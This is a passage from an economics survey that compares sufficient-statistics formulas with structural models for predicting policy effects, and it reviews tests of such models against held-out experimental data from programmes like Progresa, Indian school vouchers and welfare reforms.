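In a later paper, Andrews, Gentzkow and Shapiro proposed transparency as a criterion for structural research. Roughly, a report is transparent if readers who doubt some of its assumptions can work out what they would have concluded under their own. By this standard the matrix is useful even though it doesn't show which assumptions are correct. A reader who thinks that free parking raises the second group's logarithm by 0.5, not 0.25, can use the matrix to find that the error in b would be 0.02.

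In a comment on that paper, Stéphane Bonhomme objected that this kind of transparency does not show whether a model's predictions beyond the data are reliable. This is a serious objection for counterfactuals, because a reader can understand exactly how the data produced an estimate and still have no reason to trust it in a new setting. In the commuting example, anyone can use the matrix to correct the estimated value of a minute for free parking. But both groups chose only between cars and buses, so readers cannot use it to tell whether commuters will value a minute saved by train the same way.

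## Predictions that need only part of a model

Economists can also avoid doubtful assumptions by estimating only part of a model. Marschak had argued that the answer to a policy question often depends on only a few combinations of a model's parameters. In *Sufficient Statistics for Welfare Analysis*, Chetty (2009) showed how economists studying taxes and social insurance had turned this idea into a method. They use theory to work out which responses determine a policy's effect on welfare, then estimate only those responses, preferably from an experiment or natural experiment. Chetty called these responses sufficient statistics, because any full model that implies the same values for them also implies the same effect on welfare.

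### The cost of a small tax

Suppose a city taxes downtown parking at $4 a day and 10,000 drivers pay it. The city raises the tax by 10 cents, and 50 drivers stop parking there. The other 9,950 together pay $995 more a day, but the city receives that money, so it isn't a loss to society. The 50 who stopped lose almost nothing, because they valued the space at most 10 cents more than they were paying. But the city no longer collects $4 from each of them, so the increase costs society about 50 × $4 = $200 a day.

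Arnold Harberger popularized this calculation in 1964. Let x be the quantity of the taxed good, u(x) its value to buyers in dollars and c(x) the cost of producing it. If the government hands the revenue back as a lump sum, welfare is

W(t) = [u(x) − c(x) − tx] + tx.

The bracket is what buyers and sellers gain between them. They have already chosen x to make it as large as possible, so a small change in x barely affects it. A higher tax therefore lowers the bracket only by the extra tax on the units people still buy, which is x for each dollar of tax. Revenue, the last term, rises by x plus t times the change in x. Adding the two gives

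dW/dt = −x + x + t(dx/dt) = t(dx/dt).

Economists call this an envelope argument. The city doesn't need to know whether the 50 drivers switched to the bus or started working from home, or how much tastes vary among the rest. If garages lower their prices in response to the tax, drivers gain what the owners lose, so the price cut doesn't change the total. The result also holds in discrete choice models such as the logit, where the change in an option's share replaces dx/dt. A full structural analysis would have to estimate demand and supply for every good affected.

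The estimated response still has to be the one the policy would cause. An experiment that charged a few randomly chosen drivers an extra 10 cents would leave garage prices unchanged, so the response it measured might differ from the response to a city-wide tax. The formula also leaves out taxes in other markets. If more expensive parking leads some people to work less, the government also loses income tax. Lawrence Goulder and Roberton Williams, whom Chetty cites, argued that ignoring the income tax had biased earlier estimates of the cost of taxing goods by an order of magnitude.

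### How generous should unemployment benefits be?

Unemployment benefits help people when they most need money, but they also weaken the incentive to find work. In 1978 Martin Baily derived a formula that weighs these effects in a simple model, and Chetty later showed that it holds in a broad class of models in which people can also save, borrow and insure themselves privately. The net gain from a slightly higher benefit, paid for by a tax on workers, is

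[u′(c_u) − u′(c_e)] / u′(c_e) − ε/e.

Here c_u and c_e are a person's consumption when unemployed and employed, and u′ is the value of an extra dollar at that level of consumption. e is the probability of having a job, and ε is the percentage by which unemployment rises when the benefit rises by 1%. The first term is the extra value of a dollar to someone out of work. The second is the extra cost to workers, who pay 1 + ε/e dollars for each additional dollar of benefit because more people claim it. The Baily–Chetty condition is that the two terms are equal at the best benefit level.

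Jonathan Gruber put estimates into this formula in 1997. Using differences in benefits across American states, he found that losing a job cuts consumption by a fraction 0.24 − 0.28b, where b is the benefit as a share of the previous wage. With a benefit of half the wage, consumption falls by 10%. The extra value of a dollar to someone out of work is roughly this fall multiplied by the person's degree of risk aversion. If risk aversion is 2, the extra value is 20%, so raising the benefit is worthwhile only if ε/e is below 0.20.

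Suppose that a 10% rise in benefits raises unemployment from 10% to 10.3%. Then ε is 0.3 and ε/e is 0.33, so workers pay $1.33 to provide a dollar of benefits that is worth $1.20, and the benefit is too high. If risk aversion is 4, the same dollar is worth $1.40 and the benefit is too low. Gruber used a published estimate of the unemployment response and concluded that, when risk aversion is below 2, benefits much above half the wage would cause substantial losses. He also calculated that the best benefit was close to zero. Chetty objects to the second result because it extrapolates linearly far beyond the benefit levels Gruber observed.

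Other versions of the formula don't require a figure for risk aversion. Chetty compared the effects of benefits and severance pay on how fast people find work. Severance pay doesn't reward staying unemployed, so if it slows people's job search, they were probably short of money. He found a small gain from raising American benefits above about half the wage. Robert Shimer and Iván Werning instead used the lowest wage that unemployed people would accept, and found a large gain. They warned, however, that the available estimates of how that wage responds to benefits were unreliable.

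Chetty presents this choice of formulas as an advantage, since researchers can use whichever one suits their data. Researchers can also check the formulas against one another, because all three measure the same gain. For benefits of about half the wage, the three formulas have given a substantial loss, a small gain and a large gain, so at least some of the estimates or assumptions must be wrong.

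### When the sufficient statistics are not sufficient

In *Sufficient Statistics Revisited*, Kleven (2020) identifies three assumptions behind such formulas: the reform is small, government policy is the only source of inefficiency, and restrictions on preferences and the tax system reduce the number of responses to estimate. Without the third assumption, the formula for a tax reform includes the response of every good in every period to every price and to income, far too many responses to estimate.

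**Responses to past reforms.** Suppose the city raised the parking tax and cut bus fares on the same day. Economists can use the fall in parking to judge that package, but not to work out what either change would do alone. For this reason, Kleven argues against using the total response to a reform as the main object of research. To advise on a different reform, economists need separate estimates of how people respond to prices and to incomes, and those responses must hold in the new setting.

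They may not hold even when only one tax changes, because the people close to giving up a good at a low tax differ from those close to giving it up at a high one. This matters most when economists use a formula to find the best tax. Emmanuel Saez showed that the best top rate of income tax, τ, satisfies τ/(1 − τ) = 1/(aε) if the government puts no weight on extra income for the very rich. The number a describes how income is spread at the top and is about 2 in the United States. The number ε is the percentage by which top incomes rise when the share of each extra dollar that people keep rises by 1%. If ε is 0.25, the best rate is 67%. But the ε in the formula is its value at the best rate, which may differ from its value at today's rate. If ε rises with the tax and reaches 0.5 at a rate of 50%, the best rate is 50%. Kleven calls it a "trick" to describe such a number as a sufficient statistic,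 since finding it requires knowing how people respond at tax rates that nobody has tried.

**Large reforms.** Suppose the city raises the parking tax from $4 to $8 and the number of drivers who park falls from 10,000 to 8,000. Multiplying the old tax by the 2,000 drivers who leave gives a cost of $8,000 a day. This is too low, because the last drivers to leave were paying almost $8 in tax. If drivers leave at a steady rate as the tax rises, the average tax at which they leave is $6 and the cost is $12,000. Without that assumption, Chetty's bounds put the cost between $4 and $8 for each driver who leaves, or $8,000 to $16,000 in total.

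In one of Kleven's examples, a sales tax rises from 10% to 30%, and the cost is almost 80% larger than the small-reform formula implies. Even the larger figure assumes that the elasticity of demand stays the same. Without that assumption, economists would also have to estimate how the reform changes the elasticity, and they often can't agree on its current value. Kleven concludes that applying these formulas to real reforms means assuming a particular utility function, which makes the approach structural. He is right about predictions for untried taxes, but if the city has tried both $4 and $8, Chetty's bounds require only that parking never increases as the tax rises.

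The envelope argument assumes that people choose well. Suppose the city adds the parking tax to a monthly bill, and drivers respond to it only 40% as strongly as to the price on the sign. A 10-cent tax increase then drives away 20 people instead of 50. Drivers about to give up parking act as if the $4 tax were $1.60, so the space is worth only $1.60 more to them than it costs to provide. The loss is 20 × $1.60 = $32, while the usual formula gives 20 × $4 = $80. Chetty, Adam Looney and Kory Kroft derived this correction, which requires estimates of the responses to both the tax and the price, and assumes that people choose correctly when they can see the full price.

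Harm to other people requires a different correction. If each parked car imposes a total of $5 in congestion costs on other people, losing 50 cars reduces the city's revenue by $200 but saves other people $250, so the tax rise produces a net gain of $50 a day. Kleven shows that the formulas can include such costs, but warns that the costs may be harder to estimate than the behavioural response.

Another of these formulas gave the wrong answer when economists applied it to income tax. Martin Feldstein had argued that the response of taxable income is enough to calculate the tax's cost, whether people work less or hide more of what they earn. This assumes that hiding the last dollar uses up real resources worth as much as the tax it saves. Yuriy Gorodnichenko and colleagues examined a large tax cut in Russia and found that reported income responded strongly but real earnings did not, and that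 hiding income used up few resources. Feldstein's formula therefore greatly overstated the cost of the tax. Chetty concedes that sufficient statistics are easier to misuse than structural models, because researchers can calculate an answer without checking the model behind it.

### Finding someone who already faces the new budget

Theory can also show where to look in existing data for the effect of a policy that doesn't exist yet. Todd and Wolpin give the example of a new benefit b for women who don't work. With the benefit, a woman with unearned income y and wage w can consume y + b if she stays at home and y + w if she works. Since y + w = (y + b) + (w − b), she has the same two choices as a woman without the benefit whose unearned income is y + b and whose wage is w − b.

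Suppose a woman has a weekly income of $100 from other sources and could earn $300 by working. With a benefit of $50, paid only if she doesn't work, she would have $150 if she stays at home and $400 if she works. A woman with $150 of other income and a wage of $250 already faces this choice. If 70% of women in the first position work now and 62% in the second, the predicted effect of the benefit is to lower the share of the first group who work by 8 percentage points. Repeating the comparison for every woman in the sample gives the predicted overall effect, without any formula for utility or distribution of unseen tastes.

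The prediction assumes that women in the two positions have the same mix of tastes, and that they value a dollar of benefit the same as a dollar of other income. If some women are ashamed to claim the benefit, fewer will stop working than the comparison implies. The data must also include enough women with the matching incomes and wages. Surveys usually record wages only for people who work, and Todd and Wolpin note that filling in the missing wages requires an assumption about their distribution.

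Todd and Wolpin argue that the method fails if the benefit depends on earnings. Their claim is too strong when women choose only whether to work. If the $50 benefit falls by 10 cents for each dollar earned, the woman in the example has $150 at home and $420 at work, so she can be matched with someone who has $150 of other income and a wage of $270.

The method fails if women also choose their hours. Suppose a woman earns $10 an hour and loses 50 cents of benefit for each dollar earned. She keeps $5 an hour for the first ten hours, when the benefit runs out, and the full $10 after that. If each person in the existing data keeps a constant amount per hour, nobody has faced this set of choices. A woman with $150 of unearned income and a wage of $5 has the same options up to ten hours, and one with $100 and a wage of $10 has the same options beyond that, but neither woman's choice shows how many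 hours the first woman would choose from the whole range. Predicting that requires a model of how she trades off income against time. Similar problems arise if the benefit leads women to have more children, or if working now raises their future wages.

### From people at one margin to people at another

The bus-pass experiment described earlier measured the pass's effect only on commuters who got the pass because of the coupon. Heckman and Edward Vytlacil proposed estimating a schedule of marginal treatment effects. Each is the average effect on people with a particular level of reluctance to take the treatment, who would take it if it became slightly more attractive. The effect of a new policy is then an average of these effects over the people who would take the treatment because of the policy.

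With the half-price coupon, 30% of commuters bought a pass, the average was 3.0 trips a week, and the pass added four trips a week for each person persuaded to buy it. Suppose another random group gets 80% off, half of them buy a pass, and their average is 3.4 trips. The additional 20% of commuters who buy raise the average by 0.4 trips, so the pass adds only two trips a week for each of them. This gives the city some evidence that the effect shrinks as the pass reaches more reluctant people.

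If the city makes the pass free and everyone takes it, the half of commuters whom no coupon persuaded to get a pass will now have one. Suppose the pass never reduces anyone's bus travel, and never adds more trips for more reluctant people than for less reluctant ones. It then adds between zero and two trips for each of these commuters, so the city-wide average would be between 3.4 and 4.4. Magne Mogstad, Andres Santos and Alexander Torgovitsky developed a general way to compute such bounds from several instruments. The calculation assumes that making the pass free doesn't change how having one affects travel. If free passes made the buses so crowded that people avoided them, the bounds could be wrong.

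### A new rule for interest rates

A similar approach can work in macroeconomics, where the Lucas critique had seemed to require a full model. McKay and Wolf (2023), in *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?*, show how to predict the effects of a new monetary rule from the economy's responses to past policy surprises. The method requires both unexpected changes in today's interest rate and news about future rates.

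Suppose higher oil prices push inflation up by 2 percentage points this quarter and 1 point next quarter. The central bank raises interest rates by 1.5 points for each point of inflation, so rates rise by 3 points and then 1.5. Past surprises show that another point on this quarter's rate lowers this quarter's inflation by 0.5 points. Announcing now that next quarter's rate will be a point higher lowers inflation by 1.25 points this quarter and 0.5 next quarter. To predict what would happen if the bank responded with 2 points for each point of inflation, find the additions m and n to the two rates that make the new rule hold in both quarters:

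3 + m = 2 × (2 − 0.5m − 1.25n)

1.5 + n = 2 × (1 − 0.5n).

The second equation gives n = 0.25, and the first then gives m ≈ 0.19. Inflation would be about 1.6 points higher this quarter and 0.9 next quarter, compared with 2 and 1 under the old rule.

An older method, from Sims and Tao Zha in 1995, uses only surprises in the current rate. It imposes the new rule this quarter with one surprise and next quarter with another. In the example, it predicts 1.75 points of extra inflation this quarter instead of 1.6, because people don't yet expect the tougher policy next quarter. McKay and Wolf avoid this error by making all the changes at the start, so people expect the new rule to hold throughout.

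This method escapes the Lucas critique under two assumptions. People must care only about the path of interest rates they expect, whether it comes from a new rule or from departures from the old one. The effects of a change in that path must also be proportional to its size and the same in good times and bad. Many standard macroeconomic models satisfy both assumptions once economists linearize them, as they routinely do. But the first fails if people use interest rates to infer something the central bank knows and they don't, because a new rule then changes what they can infer from a rate rise. It fails for a similar reason in models like the one behind Lucas's Phillips curve, in which producers must guess why prices are rising. The second assumption makes the method unsuitable for predicting the effects of a new inflation target, because a new target would change the economy's long-run position.

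In theory, the method needs a separate surprise for every future quarter. McKay and Wolf had two well-known series, one of short-lived rate changes and one of more gradual changes, so they chose the combination that came closest to each new rule. For a shock to investment, they closely reproduced four of the five rules they tried, but not a fixed interest rate.

In *Evaluating Monetary Policy Counterfactuals*, Caravello, McKay and Wolf (2026) found that most of the available evidence concerns fairly short-lived interest-rate changes, so they used structural models only to fill in the effects of longer-lasting ones. Adding the models changed the results little in two of their three applications. Those results implied that policy could have made output much steadier since the Second World War, and that the US Federal Reserve would have wanted rates well below zero in the Great Recession.

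The third application was the inflation that began in 2021. Caravello and colleagues' statistical forecasts implied that it would last, so the effects of distant interest rates mattered much more. In standard models, the Federal Reserve could have lowered inflation with little or no short-run loss of output by promising higher rates later. This result was almost the same whether the models treated households as identical or let their incomes and savings differ. In models where firms give less weight to the distant future when they set prices, the promise had little effect. Both kinds of model fit the evidence on short-lived rate changes, so that evidence can't show which prediction is right.

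## Testing choice models against experiments and policy changes

Once a government or charity has carried out a policy, economists can check whether a model would have predicted the result. They estimate the model from data that the policy did not affect, use it to predict what people would do under the policy, and compare the prediction with what people did. The comparison gives direct evidence on whether estimated preferences are useful for forecasting, though it can't show that every part of the model is true.

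### Early forecasts

In the early 1970s, before the BART subway opened, McFadden's team studied how people in the San Francisco Bay Area travelled to work. The team used those choices to predict that 6.3% of commuters would use the subway, and 6.2% did. The official forecast, from a gravity model, was 15%. McFadden later said that his team had been lucky to come so close, given the margin of error, but luck alone is unlikely to explain why its forecast was so much more accurate than the official one.

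In 1985, David Wise tested a model of housing demand against a randomized experiment that offered rent subsidies to some low-income families. He estimated the model from the families without the offer, used it to predict the subsidy's effect on the others, and compared the prediction with the measured effect. Todd and Wolpin know of no earlier test of this kind and note that hardly anyone followed Wise's example for two decades.

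Robin Lumsdaine, James Stock and Wise tested models of retirement against a policy change at a single firm. The firm's pension plan gave workers a strong reason to stay until 55 and then to leave before 65. In 1982 the firm offered a bonus to workers over 55 who retired. They estimated several models on data from before 1982 and compared the forecasts with the departures that followed. A dynamic model, in which workers weigh the value of leaving now against the value of leaving later, predicted the effect of the bonus better than a probit, a statistical equation for the chance of leaving that did not model the decision. The structural school would expect this result, because the dynamic model could treat the bonus as money for leaving now, and workers' behaviour under the old pension rules had already shown how they respond to such money. Still, this was one firm in one year, and other things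 may also have changed in 1982.

### Holding back part of an experiment

Suppose an experiment offers a school subsidy to 1,000 poor families, chosen at random from 2,000. An economist estimates preferences from the 1,000 families without the offer, predicts how many families with the offer will send their children to school, and compares the prediction with how many did. The families with the offer are the holdout sample, because the economist did not use their choices to estimate preferences.

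Economists hold back some data to test a model because they usually adjust the model until it fits the data they use. A good fit to those data therefore proves little, and very different models can fit equally well. It is harder to predict how families behaved in the half of an experiment that was held back, because they faced a choice that nobody in the other half faced.

Randomization makes it easier to tell why a forecast was wrong. Families got the offer at random, so both groups should have the same mix of tastes, including tastes that no survey recorded. They also lived through the same harvests and wage changes. If the forecast misses by more than sampling error allows, the economist can't blame unusual families or an unusual year, so the model must be wrong. Galiani and Pantano point out that a forecast for another region or decade could miss for either of those reasons, even if the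 model is right.

But a control group can't show everything that matters under a new policy. Suppose there is a stigma to claiming the $50 weekly benefit for women who don't work, from the earlier example. A woman who minds the stigma as much as losing $20 will value the benefit at only $30, and one who minds it as much as losing $60 won't claim at all. The control group has no benefit to claim, so the stigma doesn't affect anyone's choices there. Models that set the stigma at $0, $20 or $60 will therefore fit that group equally well but make different forecasts.

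Economists can estimate how strong the stigma is from the number of women in the treatment group who stay at home but don't claim the benefit. If the survey wrongly counts some women as eligible, the error will look like stigma. Todd and Wolpin therefore suggest estimating a model that includes stigma on the treatment group and using it to predict the control group's behaviour. The economist removes the benefit from the model, which also removes the stigma, and checks whether the model predicts how many women in the control group work. To forecast the effects of a different benefit, the economist must assume that it would carry the same stigma.

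Holding data back also leaves the researcher with less information for estimating preferences. Todd and Wolpin say there would be no rigorous case for holding data back if researchers never adjusted their models to suit the data. Frank Schorfheide and Wolpin's argument assumes that researchers do. They imagine a policymaker who has run an experiment with one level of subsidy and wants to know the effects of others. She hires two modellers and rewards them for how well their models fit. If they can see all the data, each has a reason to tailor the model to it and then report a fit that makes the model look better than it is. If she withholds some of the data and asks the modellers to predict it, tailoring helps them less.

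In Schorfheide and Wolpin's numerical example, the control and treatment groups are the same size, and the policymaker's risk of a bad decision is lowest when she withholds either group from the modellers. Withholding data can therefore be worthwhile even though it leaves the modellers with less to work with, but half the sample isn't always the right share to withhold. If the modellers are scrupulous or there is very little data, she might do better to give them everything.

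### Paying Mexican families to send children to school

The best-known test of this kind concerns Progresa, a programme that Mexico launched in 1997. It paid poor rural families for each child who regularly attended school in grades 3 to 9. The payments were larger in the higher grades and, from grade 7, larger for girls than for boys. The school payments and smaller health and nutrition benefits together came to about a quarter of family income. The government randomly chose 320 of the 506 villages in the experiment to start in 1998 and kept the other 186 as controls.

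In *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model* (2003), a draft of their 2006 article, Todd and Wolpin estimated a dynamic model using only families that had not yet received any money. In the model, a married couple decides each year whether to have another child and whether each existing child will go to school, stay at home or, from age 12, work for pay.

No family in these data had ever received money for sending a child to school, so Todd and Wolpin predicted the response to a subsidy from differences in children's wages, which depended partly on how far the village was from a city. As with the benefit for women who don't work, a family offered the subsidy faces the same choice as one with more income and a lower wage, in this case the child's. The method works only if parents treat a peso of subsidy like a peso of wages.

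The table compares the model's predictions for the treatment villages in 1998 with the attendance the survey recorded there.

| Children | Predicted attendance | Actual attendance |
|---|---|---|
| Ages 6–11, both sexes | 97.1% | about 98.6% |
| Girls 12–15 | 74.9% | 74.4% |
| Boys 12–15 | 77.1% | 76.3% |
| Girls 12–13 | 85.7% | 86.9% |
| Boys 12–13 | 87.6% | 89.4% |
| Girls 14–15 | 51.3% | 57.3% |
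| Boys 14–15 | 65.6% | 61.2% |

(The draft's predictions for younger and older girls are both too low while its prediction for all girls is slightly too high, so one of these figures is probably a slip.)

The predicted and actual totals are very close. Among the oldest children, though, the model predicts a gap of 14 percentage points between boys and girls, and the actual gap was 4. That age group included only 78 girls, so sampling error could move their attendance rate by about 11 points either way, and we can't tell from this test whether the model is wrong about them.

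Attendance is also fairly easy to predict, because most children would have gone to school without the subsidy. The effect of the subsidy is harder to predict. In the experiment, it raised attendance among girls aged 12 to 15 by 7.9 to 10.3 percentage points, depending on the method of comparison. The model predicted 10.1 points when Todd and Wolpin applied it to the treatment villages before the programme, and slightly less than 7.9 when they applied it to the control villages. For boys, the measured effect was smaller and mostly indistinguishable from zero, but the model predicted about the same effect as for girls. Its prediction of boys' attendance with the subsidy was still accurate, probably because it underestimated their attendance without the subsidy by a few points and overestimated the increase, so the two errors offset each other.

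The predictions were worst for children who had finished sixth grade but fallen behind. They were too high by 7.2 percentage points for girls and 8.4 for boys. However, these groups were small, and Todd and Wolpin had restricted their sample to families without land. Among all families, the effect on boys was about as large as the effect on girls.

Orazio Attanasio, Costas Meghir and Ana Santiago studied the same experiment with a different model, in which the decision about each child is separate from decisions about siblings. They estimated it on both the treatment and control villages, which let them drop the assumption that parents treat subsidies like wages. But this left no group that had not been used in estimation on which to test the model.

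Both teams used their models to redesign the subsidy. Nearly all children attended grades 3 to 5 with or without it, so payments for those grades did little to change attendance. Todd and Wolpin calculated that the government could drop those payments, raise the ones for grades 6 to 9 by about 45%, and spend roughly the same per family. The share finishing ninth grade would then rise by a further 3.4 percentage points among girls and 3.8 among boys, though slightly fewer children would finish sixth grade. Attanasio and his co-authors also favoured moving the money to older children. According to CEDIL's *Combining economic modelling and randomised controlled trials* (2021), they estimated that this would double the programme's effectiveness.

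The agreement between two such different models is reassuring, but the experiment can't confirm the advice. Every eligible family faced the same schedule of payments, since Mexican law did not allow the government to offer different ones. The effect of the redesign depends on how older children would respond to a larger subsidy than anyone received. Todd and Wolpin's model also poorly predicts the outcome that the redesign is meant to improve. It implies that 19.8% of girls and 22.8% of boys would finish ninth grade without the programme. Among 16- to 20-year-olds from eligible families in 1997, about 31% of both girls and boys had done so. These errors are two to three times as large as the predicted gain.

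The models also differ in whether they link siblings. In Todd and Wolpin's model, cutting the early payments without raising the later ones would reduce the programme's effect on schooling by about 30%, because money for younger children helps parents keep older ones in school. A model that treats each child separately leaves this out. Phillippe Leite, Ambar Narayan and Emmanuel Skoufias later found that a much simpler model, with no planning ahead and no links between siblings, also gave reliable forecasts for Progresa and for a similar programme in Ecuador. Accurate forecasts of attendance are therefore little evidence that families plan ahead or trade one child's schooling against another's.

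### Teachers' pay in India and housing vouchers in Boston

In 2003 a charity in rural Rajasthan tried to reduce teachers' absences. Esther Duflo, Rema Hanna and Stephen Ryan studied the experiment, which covered 120 schools. In 60 schools chosen at random, teachers had to be photographed with their students at the start and end of each day, with the time recorded by the camera, and their pay depended on how many days they came. If we set the standard monthly pay at $100 for illustration, a teacher earned $100 for 20 days, plus $5 for each extra day or minus $5 for each day short of 20, with a minimum of $50. Teachers in the other schools got $100 regardless of attendance, although the charity could dismiss them for too many absences. The scheme cut absences by more than 20 percentage points.

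Duflo and her colleagues estimated a dynamic model using data on the teachers with the new contract. A teacher who has come 15 times this month earns $5 by coming again. A teacher who has come five times, with four days left, can't get above the minimum, so she earns nothing more by coming again. Comparing how often teachers come in these two situations shows how much they value money relative to a day off.

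The researchers then predicted attendance in the schools with fixed pay. If the cameras alone had raised attendance, a model in which pay explained the whole improvement should have made inaccurate predictions for those schools. The predictions were accurate, and the researchers concluded that the cameras added little to the effect of the money. They also designed a pay scheme that would have achieved the same attendance for 22% less.

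This is one of the better results in the literature, but the researchers used the same fixed-pay teachers to choose among versions of the model, to show that the chosen version worked, and to conclude that the cameras didn't matter. Two versions did about equally well. An error in the model could also have offset a real effect of the cameras.

When an experiment has two kinds of treatment, researchers can use one to estimate a model and keep the other to test it. Sebastian Galiani, Alvin Murphy and Juan Pantano did this with 541 Boston families in Moving to Opportunity, an American housing experiment. One group of 204 families received help finding a home and rent vouchers that, for the first year, they could use only in neighbourhoods with a poverty rate below 10%. Another 172 families received vouchers they could use anywhere, and 165 received no voucher.

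One study estimated how families choose among 585 neighbourhoods, using data from families with restricted vouchers and families with none. Pleasant neighbourhoods tend to have high rents, and a survey may not record what makes them pleasant, so in such models families can appear not to mind paying more. The vouchers helped with this common problem because they changed what families paid for reasons unrelated to the neighbourhood. The model reproduced how often families with unrestricted vouchers moved, and where they went.

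### Forecasts that missed

Canada's Self-Sufficiency Project topped up the earnings of long-term welfare recipients for up to three years if they found full-time work within a year. Jeremy Lise, Shannon Seitz and Jeffrey Smith fitted a model of job search to the control group in two provinces and used it to predict how quickly people offered the supplement would move from welfare into work. The forecast was very close in British Columbia, but in New Brunswick it overestimated how many people would find work.

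Lise and his colleagues could match the New Brunswick results by assuming a higher cost of job search there in their model. The cost may indeed have been higher, since the two labour markets differ, but they inferred this from the outcome they were trying to predict. A government with only the control group's data could not have known that one forecast was better than the other.

Choi's 2018 study of American welfare reform found larger errors. Under the old rules, people on welfare lost a dollar of benefits for each dollar they earned. Experiments reduced the loss to 62 cents in Minnesota and 75 cents in Vermont. A smaller loss makes work pay better, but it also raises the income of people who already work, so they may choose shorter hours. Choi estimated six versions of a model on the Minnesota control group. Some people in this group could claim welfare but didn't, so in this case the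 control group's data did show how much stigma discouraged claiming.

Several versions fitted the control group very well, especially those with a fixed cost of going to work, but none predicted the reform's effects well. In Minnesota the reform substantially reduced hours of work, while the models predicted a small fall or a rise. In Vermont it left the number of people on welfare unchanged, but the models predicted an increase.

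Galiani and Pantano suggest that Choi's model may have failed because people in Vermont had different tastes from people in Minnesota. That could explain the Vermont result but not the Minnesota one, because people there were randomly assigned to the two groups. The model was wrong about something in Minnesota, even though it fit the control group closely.

Michael Keane and Wolpin deliberately chose a holdout sample that differed from the rest of their data. They estimated a model of work, welfare, marriage and childbearing on several American states and used it to predict behaviour in Texas, where welfare was much less generous. They judged its forecasts plausible, and more plausible than those of a purely statistical model. Predicting behaviour so far outside the range of the data is a demanding test of a model. But as Galiani and Pantano note, a failure would have been hard to interpret,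 because Texans might simply be different. A success is also hard to interpret, because a difference in tastes could hide an error in the model.

Keane and Wolpin had earlier estimated a model of young men's careers up to age 26 and used it to predict their occupations up to age 44. Their model forecast white-collar employment better than a non-structural model did, but blue-collar employment worse.

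Manuela Angelucci and Attanasio studied the expansion of Progresa to Mexican cities, where the government offered the programme in only some places, not chosen at random. Their model was an Engel curve, which relates the share of a family's spending that goes on food to its total spending. Richer families in the data spent a smaller share on food, so the model predicted that the share would fall when families received the programme's cash, but the share rose. The model correctly predicted that families would spend a larger share on high-protein food, but it underestimated the increase.

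Angelucci and Attanasio suspected that the model had failed because it treated each family as having a single set of preferences. Progresa paid mothers, which may have given them more say over spending. In households headed by single women, where the payment could not shift power between spouses, the estimated Engel curve was the same before and after the programme. This supports their explanation, although they proposed it after the forecast failed. If it is right, the policy changed whose preferences counted, and better data on families' past spending would not have prevented the error.

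### Predictions made public in advance

In most of these studies, the researchers could have looked at the held-out data while building the model. In *Experimentally Validating Welfare Evaluation of School Vouchers*, Arcidiacono, Muralidharan and colleagues (2021) published their models and predictions before examining any data from the villages where the programme had run. Arcidiacono, Muralidharan and Singleton (2024, revised September 2025) reported the results in a sequel with the same title.

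The experiment took place in 180 villages in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, where families applied for vouchers to pay for private primary school. The organizers chose 90 villages at random and held a lottery for the vouchers among the applicants there. Applicants in the other 90 villages received no vouchers.

The researchers estimated two models using data from the villages without vouchers. The first was a mixed logit, which economists often use to model market demand. The second also allowed for families that would like a private school but cannot afford the fees. Both fitted the existing choices well. Without a voucher, 27% of applicants went to private schools. The first model predicted that a voucher would raise this to 55%, and the second predicted 65%. The actual figure was 85%, and the gap was too large to be explained by chance.

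Because of this error, a government that used the models to budget for 1,000 vouchers, each worth 2,600 rupees a year as in the experiment, would set aside 1.4 to 1.7 million rupees but spend 2.2 million.

The voucher programme did more than remove fees for the winners. Applicants who lost the lottery were nearly 50% more likely to attend a private school than similar applicants in villages without vouchers. Arcidiacono and his co-authors think the chance of winning led families to look at private schools they would otherwise have ignored. The models' errors were also mainly at cheap private schools, where a voucher saved families the least. The programme paid schools the full 2,600 rupees, although average fees were about 1,900, so a cheap school made a large profit on each voucher student. Some schools seem to have shared this profit with families to attract them, for example by giving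 scholarships to the winners' siblings.

The researchers then added the cost of searching and the schools' extra profit to the model, which required three more parameters, and estimated it on all the villages. The new model reproduces the choices of winners, losers and families in the other villages. This is useful evidence about what the first models lacked, but it isn't a second test, because every village was used in the estimation. The original failure is also a problem for structural forecasting in general. The preferences in the first models may have been roughly right, but the forecast failed because the programme changed how families searched and what schools offered.

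### How much a successful forecast proves

The published record is better than the voucher study suggests. Todd and Wolpin's survey lists 12 studies that tested a model on data kept out of the estimation. It describes only two, one by Choi and one by Angelucci and Attanasio, as clear failures, and a third, by Lise and his colleagues, as a mixed result. But researchers have little reason to write up a model that doesn't work, and journals have little reason to publish it, so the true rate of failure is probably higher. McFadden's forecast for BART, also made before the event, did well, but two such forecasts are too few to show how much selective publication matters.

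Passing a test is even weaker evidence for a model if researchers can revise the model after it fails. Suppose that half of all models are good enough to guide policy, and that a good model passes a test 90% of the time and a bad one 30%. Three-quarters of the models that pass are then good. If researchers can revise a failed model and test it up to twice more, with the same chances each time, about two-thirds of bad models will eventually pass, and only 60% of the models that pass will be good.

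Galiani and Pantano nevertheless prefer to let researchers see the held-out data and revise the model until it fits both samples. They argue that a strict embargo on that data would slow learning, since researchers who hear only that their model failed don't know what to fix. They have a point, because the voucher researchers learned a great deal from seeing where their forecasts went wrong. Galiani and Pantano also doubt that journals could enforce an embargo. But once researchers have used the held-out data to improve a model, they need new data to test it. Galiani and Pantano discuss, as one possibility, an embargo under which journals would reject every model that failed, but this would hide the failures that readers most need to know about.

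Economists also have no agreed standard for how close a forecast must be. Keane and Wolpin judged theirs plausible. Joseph Kaboski and Robert Townsend forecast the effects of a large lending programme in Thailand and found no statistically significant difference between their predictions and the results. That criterion is easier to meet when the data are noisy. For boys in the Progresa sample, most of the experimental estimates were not significantly different from zero, so a forecast of no effect would usually have passed too. Comparing a model's forecast with a simple alternative, such as the probit in the pension study, is more informative. It also matters whether the outcome is actual behaviour or stated intentions. A model of contraceptive use in Mozambique predicted that information about the risk of pregnancy would raise use by 4.8 percentage points, and the experiment found 4.4, but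 this was the change in women's stated intentions.

The most useful test of a model is on the policy that somebody proposes to adopt. Sanjog Misra and Harikesh Nair used a model of salespeople's effort to recommend a new pay contract to a firm. The firm adopted it, so they could compare the predicted response with the real one. More often, researchers test a model on one policy and then use it to recommend another, and the test provides less support the more the two policies differ. In Boston, Galiani, Murphy and Pantano used their model to predict the effect of letting families use vouchers wherever the poverty rate was below 20%. They found that more families would use the vouchers than under the 10% limit, and that the families as a whole would live in less poor neighbourhoods. This rule lies between the two that families in the experiment had faced, so the forecast is fairly safe. They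 also simulated a limit of 2.5%, but the successful test provides much less support for that forecast because the limit is stricter than any rule the families had faced.

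## Testing demand models against completed mergers

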